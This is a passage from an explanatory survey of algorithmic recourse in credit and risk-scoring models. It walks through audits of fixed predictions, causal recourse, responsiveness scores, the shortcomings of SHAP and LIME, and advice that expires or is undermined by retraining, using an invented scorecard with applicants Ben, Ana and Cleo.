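Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear model that uses only actionable features gives everyone recourse, unless it gives everybody the same answer. If every feature is actionable, a refused applicant can change theirs to match any possible set of values that the model would approve, and will then be approved too. "Actionable" is a demanding condition here, because the applicant must be able to reach the approved value of every feature. A cleaner on a low wage can change their income, but probably cannot raise it to match a surgeon's.

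Adding one immutable feature can remove the guarantee of recourse if the other features have limits. Suppose a model has three yes/no features that a person can change, each worth one point, and a pass mark of three. If the model also deducts more than one point for an immutable characteristic, a person with that characteristic will score below two even after making every possible change. If a linear model gave credit for income without limit, a high enough income could make up for any deduction, but scorecards usually award points in bands, which limits how much each feature can contribute.

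A model may predict well and still leave some people without recourse, so a lack of recourse is not evidence of a technical mistake. Ustun and colleagues describe a case in which people are more likely than not to repay only if they have every one of several favourable characteristics. The most accurate model would approve only those people. If one of the characteristics cannot be changed, anyone who lacks it has no recourse.

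The invented scorecard, with its pass mark of 100, shows the same effect. Ben, 40, and Ana, 23, have identical finances, and each can use a smaller share of their credit limit, raise their income, or do both.

| Share of limit used | Income | Ben's total | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 60% (now) | 30,000 (now) | 70 | 50 |
| 30 to 60% | 30,000 | 85 | 65 |
| under 30% | 30,000 | 100 | 80 |
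| over 60% | over 40,000 | 85 | 65 |
| 30 to 60% | over 40,000 | 100 | 80 |
| under 30% | over 40,000 | 115 | 95 |

Ben can pass by paying his card down below 30% of its limit, or by using between 30 and 60% of the limit and earning over 40,000. Combining the largest changes would take him to 115, more than he needs. The six rows cover everything that could help Ana today, and none takes her to 100, so her refusal is a fixed prediction.

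Cleo has 80 points and is missing only the 35 for having no late payment in the last 24 months. She made a late payment six months ago, so she can only wait another 18 months.

### From a changed feature to an action

The table assumes that Ben can raise his income without affecting anything else. In practice, one change often causes others. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a person who earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and applies to a lender whose model requires

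salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

The applicant's current total is $200,000. A method that changes one feature at a time would recommend either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance. The total would then be $85,000 plus five times $28,000, or $225,000, so the applicant would need a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

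To calculate this, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on its causes.

1. Work out what is particular to this person. Saving 30% of $75,000 would give $22,500, so the other $2,500 in the account must come from something else.
2. Set the salary to its new value of $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

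They then search for the easiest action instead of the nearest set of features. The raise changes both features, so it moves the applicant further from their present position than adding $5,000 to the balance would. But it takes only about half as much effort by the paper's measure, because the additional savings follow from the raise.

Advice can also fail because changing one feature changes another. A better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets their length of employment. In the model that Ustun and colleagues trained on the German data, four or more years in the current job counted in an applicant's favour and a year or less counted against them, so someone who changed jobs to earn more could gain points for income but lose them for length of employment. Karimi and colleagues show that, in general, changing just the listed features leads to the promised result only if those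 features do not affect any others in the model. People could try to keep the other features constant, but that also takes effort, which the usual measures of difficulty leave out.

Beretta gives an example of a counterfactual that isn't useful advice. A student fails a multiple-choice exam with five correct answers out of ten. It may be true that the student would have passed by answering A to question 3 and B to question 6, but for next week's retake, they need to be told to study derivatives and integrals.

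The main difficulty with the causal approach, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the true causal model is rarely known. They reply that methods without a causal model also make a causal assumption, that the features do not affect each other, and this is clearly false for salary and savings. But a mistaken causal model can be just as harmful. If the applicant spends the whole raise, their total will reach only $210,000 and the lender will refuse them again. The lender can avoid promising too much by telling the applicant that its model requires a total of $225,000 and that the raise is one likely way to reach it.

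### Limits that differ from person to person

Most methods use the same list of actionable features for everyone. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, argue that the list should depend on the individual. In their optimisation problem, each person has their own cost function and their own set of feasible actions, a subset of the general set. They separate hard limits, the features a person cannot change, from soft preferences, which reflect how difficult the person finds each remaining change. An applicant might be able to raise their income easily, but by no more than 10%, and to increase their savings by half, but only with great difficulty.

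Budde and colleagues propose asking people what they can change before generating any advice. Applicants could mark the features they cannot change, then rank the others by difficulty or give each one a score. If a system asks only for reactions to its suggestions, the first ones may be impossible to follow. Some software already accepts such limits. For example, *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) lets users freeze a feature or restrict its range.

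Hard limits on which features a person can change matter a great deal. Budde and colleagues tested such limits on artificial loan data modelled on the German dataset, where applicants could in principle change four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They gave a solver the exact equations behind the data and randomly restricted which of the four each person could change.

| Features each person could change | Share for whom the solver found recourse |
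|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

These figures probably overstate how many people would have no recourse, because the solver also rejected results that would be unusual in the data. When Budde and colleagues dropped that requirement, the solver succeeded more often, though the downward trend remained. The limits were simulated, so the experiment did not measure how many features real applicants can change. It still shows that an audit based on a general list can seriously overestimate recourse.

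Preferences had a milder effect. When applicants ranked the four features but ruled none of them out, the solver still succeeded for 96%. When the solver ignored the rankings, 61% of people were told to change one of their least preferred features. When it took the rankings into account, that share was still 44% under one typical weighting. The solver may therefore recommend a change that a person ranked last because it is impossible, which is a good reason to ask people separately what they cannot do and what they would rather not do.

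Ben could lose his recourse in the same way. Suppose he cannot work more hours because he cares for a parent in the evenings, and after paying rent he can only afford to bring his card balance down to 40% of the limit. His best total is then 85. An auditor working from the general list would still record that he has recourse, and people might blame him for not using it.

Such limits may also restrict some groups more than others. In a simulation, Budde and colleagues divided people into those likely to be able to change their income and savings and those likely to be able to change the loan's size and duration. They assigned people to these categories largely by race, which affected nothing else in the data. The effort needed for recourse then differed by race, and an audit that assumed everyone could make the same changes would have missed this disparity. Because the researchers chose the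 limits themselves, the simulation shows how such a disparity could arise, but not how large it is in practice.

### Four ways to treat age

Age does not fit neatly into any of these classes. Applicants cannot change their age on the day they apply, but it increases over time, and other features increase with it. A year later, the same person may also have a longer credit history, more time in the same job and a longer gap since their last missed payment. Researchers have treated age in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

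The simplest option is for an auditor to freeze age, as Ustun and colleagues do in all three of their datasets, including one that sorts people into age bands such as under 25 and 25 to 39. Freezing is correct for an application made today, and it prevents absurd advice to become younger. But an audit that freezes age doesn't distinguish temporary obstacles from permanent ones. Ana will leave the lowest age band within two years, while a 72-year-old who loses points for being 70 or over will always lose them, yet the audit would count both as people without recourse.

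Freezing age can also lead to contradictions if other features that depend on time can still change. In the German data, Ustun and colleagues fixed age but allowed changes to the number of years in the current home and to whether a person had spent at least four years in their current job. A search could therefore recommend that someone spend several more years in a job while their age stayed the same. The benchmark that Sabu and colleagues use has rules against such combinations in two of its three datasets. In the German data, a change in either residence or employment implies a change in age, and in the other dataset a change in education does.

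A second approach allows age to increase but not decrease. Karimi and colleagues use it in an experiment on the German data. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as a risk. A method that ignored causal relationships recommended that he become 38 and change nothing else. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They calculate that this required 42% less effort than the first recommendation.

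That percentage depends on how one compares a year with a sum of money. The experiment divides each change by the range of that feature in the data, so a year of waiting counts the same for everyone. But a loan next year may be worthless to someone who needs a car to start a job next week. The experiment also included only gender, age, loan amount and loan duration, so growing older could not improve the man's employment record or credit history.

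A more realistic approach treats waiting as the action and age as one of many features that it changes. Let x(t) be the features a person will have in t months if they carry on as they are. The optimisation problem is then to find the smallest t at which some feasible action a gives f(x(t) + a) = +1. With t set to zero, this is the original problem. Ana has no solution until her 25th birthday, when either of Ben's two routes would also work for her. Cleo has none for 18 months, after which she need not change anything. The 72-year-old has no solution at any value of t.

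Beretta similarly argues that the feasibility of an action can vary greatly once time is considered, and that methods that ignore time risk worsening inequalities for disadvantaged groups. For example, the same delay can do much more harm to an applicant without savings than to one who has them.

Whether waiting counts as recourse is partly a matter of definition. Ustun and colleagues define recourse by what a person can change, and Ana does not change her age by waiting for her birthday. In practice, counting waiting as recourse would also let a lender claim that every young applicant has it, because they will all get older. An honest auditor would report that Ana has no recourse today and give the date when she will. Even that date is uncertain, because banks regularly retrain their models and, as Turbal and colleagues point out, a change that works under one model can fail under another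 equally accurate one.

The remaining approach is to take age out of the model, whether or not the law requires it. On the invented scorecard, the lender would also have to choose a new pass mark, because nobody could score more than 95 without the age points. With a pass mark of 80, the lender would judge everyone as it now judges applicants aged 25 or over. Ana could then pass by paying her card balance down to below 30% of the limit.

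Removing age does little, however, if another feature takes its place. Suppose the lender replaced the 20 points for age with 20 points for a credit history of at least seven years. If Ana took out her first card at 18, she would still have to wait until she was 25. A 40-year-old who had never borrowed would also lose the points. A program that treated length of credit history as an ordinary number might even recommend that Ana increase hers to seven years. Ustun and colleagues found a comparable problem when they left gender out of a model. The difficulty of obtaining recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk.

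The data used to build a model can also put young people at a disadvantage. Ustun and colleagues note that young adults in the United States often lack the credit history to qualify for loans, so lenders have fewer records of how this group repays. To imitate this, they trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. The median young adult seeking approval had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. Both tests treated age as unchangeable, so recording that it is immutable would not by itself have revealed the difference.

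### Past defaults and late payments

A late payment is also a fact about the past, but its effect depends on how the lender records it. Ustun and colleagues found this when they examined why some models trained on credit card data left people without recourse. They ran the audit with a feature held fixed, then with it free to change. If people had recourse only in the second run, that feature was the obstacle. In this case, the feature was a record of whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a record of whether the person has defaulted recently, which would allow the model to provide recourse.

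This is a real improvement only if waiting counts as a change a person can make. Someone who defaulted last month cannot change that fact today under either wording, but the word "recently" makes the obstacle temporary instead of permanent. Cleo is in this position. Sometimes a person can act first and then wait, like the German consumer who settles a payment disruption and gains further SCHUFA points two years later.

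Researchers have not treated late payments consistently. Ustun and colleagues treated them as unchangeable in the credit card data but allowed them to change in their other two datasets. As a result, one list of changes for a 28-year-old included reducing the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero. Nobody can do that unless the record is wrong and they have it corrected.

The same list included increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. An applicant who followed this suggestion would fall two months behind on a debt in order to get a loan. The suggestion appeared because the model had given such late payments a positive weight, which can happen when several features measure nearly the same thing. The model trained on the German data also gave a small positive weight to missed payments. The search worked correctly in both cases, since a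 person can miss a payment. To prevent such advice, someone has to exclude harmful changes from the action set, and preferably also ask why the model gives them positive weight.

Cleo's prospects depend largely on how far back the lender looks for late payments. With the current 24-month window, she will have 115 points in a year and a half if her finances stay the same, and she could drop one band in income or card use and still pass. Another late payment before then would restart the 24 months. With a 12-month window, she would have to wait only six months. If the lender counted late payments of any age, she would stay at 80 points permanently.

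## How often do models leave people with nothing they can change?

Audits of credit models have found that between 0.2% and 53% of refused applicants had no recourse. The range is wide because the result depends on the data, the model and the changes the auditor assumes people can make. The researchers trained these models themselves on public data, so the figures show what ordinary modelling methods can produce, not how often real lenders leave applicants with nothing they can change.

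### The first audits

In 2019, Ustun and colleagues used linear models to study how a developer's routine choices affect recourse. One dataset had 16 features for each of 30,000 credit card holders, and the models predicted who would default on an upcoming payment. They assumed that people could change how they spent and repaid, and could gain more education, but nothing else.

The researchers trained nine versions of the model, each with a different penalty on the size of the weights. Developers use this kind of penalty to keep models simple, because it pushes some weights to zero, which removes those features. Raising the penalty barely affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. When the penalty was low, everyone had recourse. As it rose, the models dropped features that people could change, and some people were left with no way to get approved. Recourse also became harder for the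 people who still had it. The median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under a low penalty and by 39 under a high one. A developer who picked the most accurate version could leave some people without recourse, even though another version, almost as accurate, would have provided it to everyone.

Ustun and colleagues trained another model after removing 14,380 people under 35 from a set of 112,500 records. Leaving out even this small share made recourse much harder for young adults, whether or not they later got into financial difficulty. The differences were smaller for other age groups.

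### Listing everything a person can reach

The 2019 method works only for linear models. In *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues developed a test that works for any model. They list every combination of features a person could reach, which they call the reachable set, and run the model on each one. If any combination leads to approval, the person has recourse; otherwise, the person has a fixed prediction.

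The six combinations of card use and income in the earlier table for Ben and Ana form a small reachable set, which omits changes that would lower their scores. Ben passes in three of the six and Ana in none. Real models have too many combinations to list by hand, so Kothari and colleagues use a solver to generate them.

1. The auditor writes down the rules for each feature, including which features must change together. For example, someone who adds two years to their account history also gets two years older.
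2. The solver finds the smallest change that obeys the rules and adds the resulting features to the list.
3. It rules out that change and searches again, until no permitted change remains.
4. The auditor runs the model on everything in the list.

The list grows very quickly with the number of features. To keep it manageable, Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that do not affect one another, make a list for each group and then combine them. An auditor can reuse the lists for other models, because what a person can reach does not depend on the model. A list too long to finish may still prove that someone has recourse, but it cannot prove that they have none. The method requires features with a limited number of values, so Kothari and colleagues sorted amounts such as income into bands.

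Sometimes an auditor can show that a person has recourse without running the model on the combinations of features that person could reach. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and 50 of them have features that a refused applicant could reach. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50, so the applicant has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three public datasets. Logistic regression is a linear method, while XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions.

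| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model consistently left the fewest people without recourse. The random forest did so for almost nobody on the largest dataset, but did worse than the other two models on the smaller ones. On the home equity data, the random forest and XGBoost models were about equally accurate, so Kothari and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose XGBoost to reduce the number of fixed predictions.

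That advice applies only to the models they trained. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit of the same three datasets. Its figures for logistic regression and random forests matched the earlier audit's, but its XGBoost model gave fixed predictions to 53.1% of refused applicants in the home equity data, compared with 22.3% before. The two teams probably tuned XGBoost differently, since they treated the same number of features as changeable. A lender therefore needs to audit the exact model it plans to use, and to repeat the audit whenever it retrains that model.

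Developers can often provide recourse without losing much accuracy. A model can still reject someone as they are now, as long as it would approve at least one combination of features they could attain. Kothari and colleagues suggest that developers count fixed predictions when choosing a model's settings, as they already do with errors.

Accuracy and recourse do sometimes conflict. Kothari and colleagues give an invented lending example with two yes/no features, whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Neither can change from yes to no. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, and none of them has recourse. Of these 42, 27 would default and 15 would repay, so approving them all would add 12 errors. A real lender would never find out that the 15 would have repaid, because it sees whether people repay only if it lends to them.

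### What the audits assume

Kothari and colleagues say their audit used only constraints that nobody could dispute and that apply to everyone. They recommend using such an audit to identify harmful models but not to certify a model as safe, because real applicants face further limits. If the constraints are indisputable, the true share of people without recourse is at least as high as the audit found.

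Some of the constraints are open to dispute, however. In the German data, only nine of the 36 features could change, and the size and length of the loan were not among them. Applicants can usually ask for a smaller loan, and Ustun and colleagues had allowed this in their own work on the German data, where one list of changes included reducing a loan from $7,432 to $3,684. In the home equity data, Kothari and colleagues also held an external risk score constant. Such a score can change, but applicants can't change it directly, so holding it constant could make the audit miss routes that some people have.

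The constraints allow for some waiting. In the home equity data, people could let more than five years pass since their last missed payment, as long as their account history grew by the same amount. Some applicants who appear to have recourse may therefore have no way to get approved this year.

Cheon and colleagues report that the logistic regression model refused 22.9% of the 1,000 people in the German data, so its 7.4% rate of fixed predictions represents only about 17 people. All three datasets record how people managed their debts, so they mainly describe people who had already obtained credit. Applicants whom lenders turned away may have different features and fewer ways to change them.

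Ignoring the links between features leads to much larger errors. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE and the 2019 method by Ustun and colleagues, neither of which could enforce rules that connect several features. For the home equity logistic regression model, the 2019 method suggested impossible changes to 41.1% of refused applicants. When Kothari and colleagues applied only simple rules, such as that some features can only increase, about 99% of refused applicants appeared to have recourse. With the full set of rules, only 77.8% did.

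For the XGBoost model on the same data, DiCE gave impossible suggestions to 42.1% of refused applicants and no suggestion to another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse. The software's error message just recommended trying different settings, so an applicant or lender could not have told from it whether the applicant had recourse.

### Measuring how much one feature can help

A reachable set shows whether a person has recourse, but not which features would help. Cheon and colleagues therefore calculate a responsiveness score for each feature, which is the share of a person's possible changes to that feature that would bring the favourable decision:

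μⱼ(x) = (changes to feature j that lead to approval) ÷ (all possible changes to feature j).

A score of 1 means that any permitted change to the feature would work, and 0 means that none would. The calculation includes automatic effects on other features, such as a person getting older while they build up a longer account history.

On the invented scorecard, Ben has 70 points and needs 100. He uses over 60% of his credit limit, so he could move to either of two other bands. Using 30 to 60% would bring him to 85 points, and using under 30% would bring him to 100. Only one of the two moves gets him to 100, so his credit use has a responsiveness score of 0.5. His income scores 0, because even the highest band would bring him only to 85. All of Ana's features score 0, because her best single change, reducing her card use to under 30%, would bring her only to 80.

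A score of 0.5 means that a random change to Ben's card use would have an even chance of getting him the loan. That is not Ben's own chance, because he would not choose at random if he knew the scorecard. The score also depends on how the auditor divides up the feature. If the auditor counted every whole percentage from 0 to 100 except his current one as a possible change, 30 of the 100 options would bring approval and the score would fall to 0.3, even though Ben's situation would be the same.

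A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a feature is useless. Ben could get approved by reducing his card use to between 30 and 60% and raising his income to over 40,000. If he now earned 20,000, he would have 55 points, and card use and income would both score 0 because the best change to either one alone would leave him at 85. He could still pass by improving both. When every feature scores 0, the auditor has to check combinations before concluding that a person has no recourse, as is true of Ana.

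For features with a limited number of values, Cheon and colleagues calculate the score by listing every permitted change. For continuous features, they draw a random sample of the permitted changes and count how many work. In one experiment, they drew 500 for each feature. If none of the 500 works, they can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all permitted changes would. This is strong evidence that changing the feature does not help, but the sample could miss a very narrow range of values that would.

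Their audit also found that 41.0% of applicants refused by the home equity logistic regression model could get approved by changing one feature, while 36.8% needed to change two or more and 22.2% had no recourse. A single change was enough for a larger share of people in the other two datasets, including 74.2% of those refused by the German logistic regression model.

### What the usual explanations leave out

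According to Cheon and colleagues, many lenders use SHAP or LIME to choose the principal reasons that United States law requires them to give. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the prediction. LIME builds a simple linear model that approximates the real one for people similar to the applicant, and uses the simple model's weights to measure each feature's importance.

Both methods measure how a feature contributed to the current decision, not whether changing it would lead to a better one. Age contributed to Ana's refusal, but she cannot change it. Ben lost 15 of the 30 available points because of his income, but raising it would not get him the loan unless he also used less of his credit limit.

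Cheon and colleagues generated explanations with up to four features for everyone their models refused, then counted the people whose explanation included no feature that would have led to approval if changed on its own. The first column of figures below covers people for whom no single change would work, so any method that always names a feature would give at least these people such an explanation.

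| Dataset and model | Minimum possible | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, actionable features only | LIME, actionable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 74.7% | 82.3% | 93.2% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 25.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 31.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
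| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 56.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 30.6% | 31.6% |

Much of the problem in the home equity data comes from the models. Of the applicants refused by the XGBoost model, 74.7% could not have got approved by changing any single feature, so even a perfect explanation method would have failed them. SHAP failed for only a few more. In the German data, the problem came mostly from the explanation methods. Nearly three-quarters of the applicants refused by the logistic regression model could have got approved by changing one feature, but SHAP did not name such a feature for any of them.

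These figures probably exaggerate how often the explanations were useless. Cheon and colleagues would have counted an explanation as a failure even if it named exactly the two features an applicant had to change together, because neither change worked alone. The applicant might still have found it helpful, especially if told that both changes were necessary.

Leaving out features that nobody can change helped in every case, but usually not enough. It removed age and past defaults from the explanations, but could not identify which remaining features would make a difference for a particular person. Responsiveness scores can identify them, and when Cheon and colleagues used the scores to choose features, every explanation named only features that could bring approval on their own. People with no such feature got no explanation of this kind, and Cheon and colleagues suggest alerting developers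 or regulators when a person's prediction is fixed. The result was perfect because the method selects features by the same measure that they used to judge the explanations. It also depends on the action set being right.

Knowing that a feature can help may not be useful to people who don't know how far to change it, or in which direction. Cheon and colleagues studied this with an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, without sorting the amounts into bands. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another person, who earned 4,100 a month, could get approved by changing their income only if it fell by at least 581.

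Under this model, about 6% of SHAP and LIME explanations named a feature for which changing it past some threshold, in the direction most people would expect, would reliably bring approval. Responsiveness scores identified such a feature for about a third of refused applicants. For the rest, no single change met these conditions, so a better way of choosing reasons could not have given them one. A linear model avoids reversals in a feature's effect, because raising the feature always moves the score in the same direction.

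### Groups in which nobody has recourse

Checking people one at a time may not reveal why they have no recourse, or whether future applicants will have none either. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for groups with fixed predictions by finding confined regions, which are sets of feature values within which nobody has recourse.

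In the invented scorecard, two short rules cover everyone who cannot pass today, including Ana and Cleo, however good the rest of their finances are. Applicants under 25 can score at most 95, and applicants with a late payment in the last 24 months can score at most 80. From these rules, the lender can see exactly which features to reconsider.

For a linear model, Lawless and colleagues write the conditions for approval as a set of inequalities and look for the largest group in which nobody can satisfy them all. To prove that nobody in the group can, they combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For example, applicants under 25 can score at most 95 points and the pass mark is 100, so approval would require 95 to be at least 100. Their program, ReVer, searches for the group and the proof together, and took less than five seconds on average in their tests.

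Lawless and colleagues divided the people in each dataset into groups that shared the same immutable features. In the Give Me Some Credit data, those features were age, number of dependants and any history of late payments or delinquency. Everyone had recourse in 60.1% of the 715 groups, nobody did in 18.3%, and the rest were mixed. These are shares of groups rather than people, and some groups are much larger than others. The action set was generous in letting anyone raise their income to 10,000 or more a month.

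In the home equity data, everyone had recourse in 54.2% of the 155 groups, and no group was entirely without it. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have concluded that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, and would have been wrong about 37.4% of all 155. The missed cases were mostly combinations of features that are possible but rare. When Lawless and colleagues checked a separate sample of real people, they found someone with a fixed prediction in only 1.9% of the groups where everyone had seemed to have recourse. A lender with millions of applicants would encounter more of these rare cases than a test on a few thousand people.

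### Scores in official use

Lenders have reasons not to let outsiders run such audits. Ustun and colleagues point out that a company may be reluctant even to give applicants lists of changes, because people could use the lists to reconstruct its model. They mention an attempt to work out SCHUFA's score by crowdsourcing. But when an organisation publishes its scoring rules, ReVer can audit them without data about individuals.

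Lawless and colleagues audited Pennsylvania's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state publishes in its legal code. It uses 37 features, including age and gender, to predict whether someone will reoffend, and classes people with fewer than five points as low risk. The researchers held age and gender fixed but allowed everything in a person's criminal history to change. Nobody can really rewrite their record in this way, but the researchers assumed it to test whether age and gender alone can keep someone out of the low-risk class.

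ReVer found two groups of defendants in which nobody could count as low risk, however minor their record. It describes groups with rules as simple as "men aged 21 to 25". This is stronger evidence than a test on a model trained by researchers, because it concerns the state's own scoring rules. It doesn't show how many defendants belong to these groups, or how much the score affected their sentences.

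The audit applies a standard that Ustun and colleagues proposed in 2019. They argued that if a model uses age and criminal history, a defendant should be able to change the prediction by "clearing their criminal history", since otherwise some people will count as likely to reoffend solely because of their age. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested this on reoffending models trained for the paper. Among defendants whom the models predicted would reoffend, 17.3% could not change that prediction even when the test allowed their criminal histories to change.

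They then relaxed one constraint at a time for 5,084 people with fixed predictions, to find which features were responsible. Most of the fixed predictions disappeared when they allowed a change in either age at release or a record of drug abuse. Treating drug abuse as immutable is debatable, because people recover. A developer could replace the permanent label with one that covers only recent years, as with past defaults in credit data.

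Citing a 2023 Financial Times report, Lawless and colleagues also say that a model used to allocate livers for transplant in the United Kingdom excluded all young patients, however ill they were. They did not audit the model themselves. Patients who need a transplant have little they could change, so the main question is whether the model should have counted their age against them at all.

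## Does advice on what to change work for the people who receive it?

An audit can show that a refused applicant would be approved after making the right changes. The applicant still has to work out what to do, find the time and money to do it, and hope that the lender's rules haven't changed by then. Most of the evidence on how often applicants succeed comes from simulations. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that banks hold records of people who reapply after a refusal but rarely release them.

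### Turning advice into action

Advice usually mentions only a few features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the usefulness of such advice depends on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

1. Each suggested change corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
2. The training data are enough to show how a change in one feature compares with a change in another.
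3. The features matter only for this decision, and not for the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, responds consistently as a feature improves, and only ever answers yes or no.

The first assumption fails even for Ben, whose case looks simple. Suppose he owes 3,500 on a card with a limit of 5,000, and the lender tells him to bring his use below 30% of the limit. He could pay off a little over 2,000, or he could ask the card company to raise his limit to 12,000, which would bring his use down to 29% without any repayment. The lender presumably had repayment in mind, but either action would follow its advice. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of this gap between features and actions.

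Advice can also fail because of what it leaves out. If Ben gets the 2,000 by missing a payment on another debt, he gains 30 points for card use but loses 35 for the late payment, ending up with 65 points, five fewer than when he started. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a woman who is told to raise her income and lower her debt, but not that changing jobs would count against her. She may not know that the lender looks at length of employment.

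The best action often depends on how soon the person needs a loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well just stay in the job. Someone who needs credit now and can move straight to a better-paid job should hear about income instead.

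The second assumption matters because a program needs a common scale to decide which change is smallest. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither scale would reflect what that person finds easier.

Advice that helps someone get a loan can be bad for them overall. An applicant offered a job with better health insurance would be foolish to turn it down just to show a lender a longer record at their current one. Conversely, getting a raise may be harder than lowering a credit card balance, but it may be worth the extra effort because it improves much else in a person's life.

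The last assumption is often false in several ways at once. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so someone who acts slowly could pass the favoured range. Lenders decide interest rates as well as approvals, so an applicant who wants only a cheap loan may follow the advice and qualify for an expensive one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could advise applicants on how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most.

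A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to give them more control. Offering many options, or a tool for trying out changes, avoids the intrusion but gradually reveals how the model works. A modest compromise is to ask applicants which changes they cannot make, as Budde and colleagues propose, without asking why.

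### Advice that expires

Paying off a debt can take months, and getting a degree takes years. Meanwhile, wages and prices change, so a person may follow the advice exactly and still be turned down. De Toni and colleagues simulated this on three datasets by adding trends, such as fluctuations in income, while keeping the model fixed. They then checked how often the advice would still lead to a favourable decision at later steps.

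They compared three standard methods, each with a smaller and a larger safety margin, with their own method, which forecasts how a person's features will develop and looks for a change that will work at the later date. The table gives the share of recommendations that worked. For the standard methods, it gives the range across all six versions.

| Dataset | Standard, step 50 | Standard, step 100 | Time-aware, step 50 | Time-aware, step 100 |
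|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 78–92% | 7–39% | 82% | 72% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 65–100% | 43–87% | 100% | 78% |
| Census records (Adult) | 54–99% | 54–97% | 98% | 96% |

Advice on loans became much less effective over time, but most advice based on the census records continued to work. In the loan data, people could change their income and savings, and the trend affected income. The time-aware method recommended changes that included income, while the standard methods left it out. On the reoffending data, the time-aware method underestimated the trend, and two of the six standard versions did better than it by step 100. Its results on the loan data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

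These figures show that advice can stop working even if the bank does not change its model. They do not show how long a real bank's advice would last, because the researchers chose the trends and a time step does not stand for a particular number of months.

A lender might allow for changes over time by telling people to aim higher, for instance by raising their income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough today. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make it too small. New advice at the second application can also become outdated, because it takes time to follow. In their example, Alice spends years on a degree, applies again, and might then learn that she has to raise her income by 10%.

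Lenders and employers also retrain their models, and the advice itself can cause a retrained model to give a different answer. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to post code more regularly. Getting the degree would teach them software engineering, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that post something every day.

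Suppose, for example, that the company interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of being a good programmer. Of 100 applicants who post code daily, 80 are good, so the model accepts them all. The company then advises rejected applicants to post daily, and 100 of them install a tool that does it for them. Only 20 of these are good programmers. Now only 100 of the 200 daily posters are good, or 50%, so the retrained model rejects the whole group. The people who followed the advice still get no interviews, and the 80 good programmers who had always posted daily are now rejected too.

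König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if anyone who follows the advice and would be accepted by the original model would also be accepted by the best possible retrained model. This must hold whatever share of the retrained model's training data comes from people who acted on advice. They show that a method can fail this test when it recommends changing features that are only effects of being qualified, or when such features influence its recommendations.

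In their simulations, ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often failed, but a method that recommends only changes that make people better qualified remained valid across a wide range of settings. A lender using this method would advise Ben to repay his debt rather than raise his credit limit. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien saw no reason, from the applicant's side, to object to tricks that get someone a loan. But later applicants in the programming example do have a reason to object, because each trick makes the same feature less useful to them.

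### Competition for limited places

A lender with a fixed pass mark can approve everyone who reaches it, but a university with ten places or an employer with one vacancy has to turn people away however much the applicants improve.

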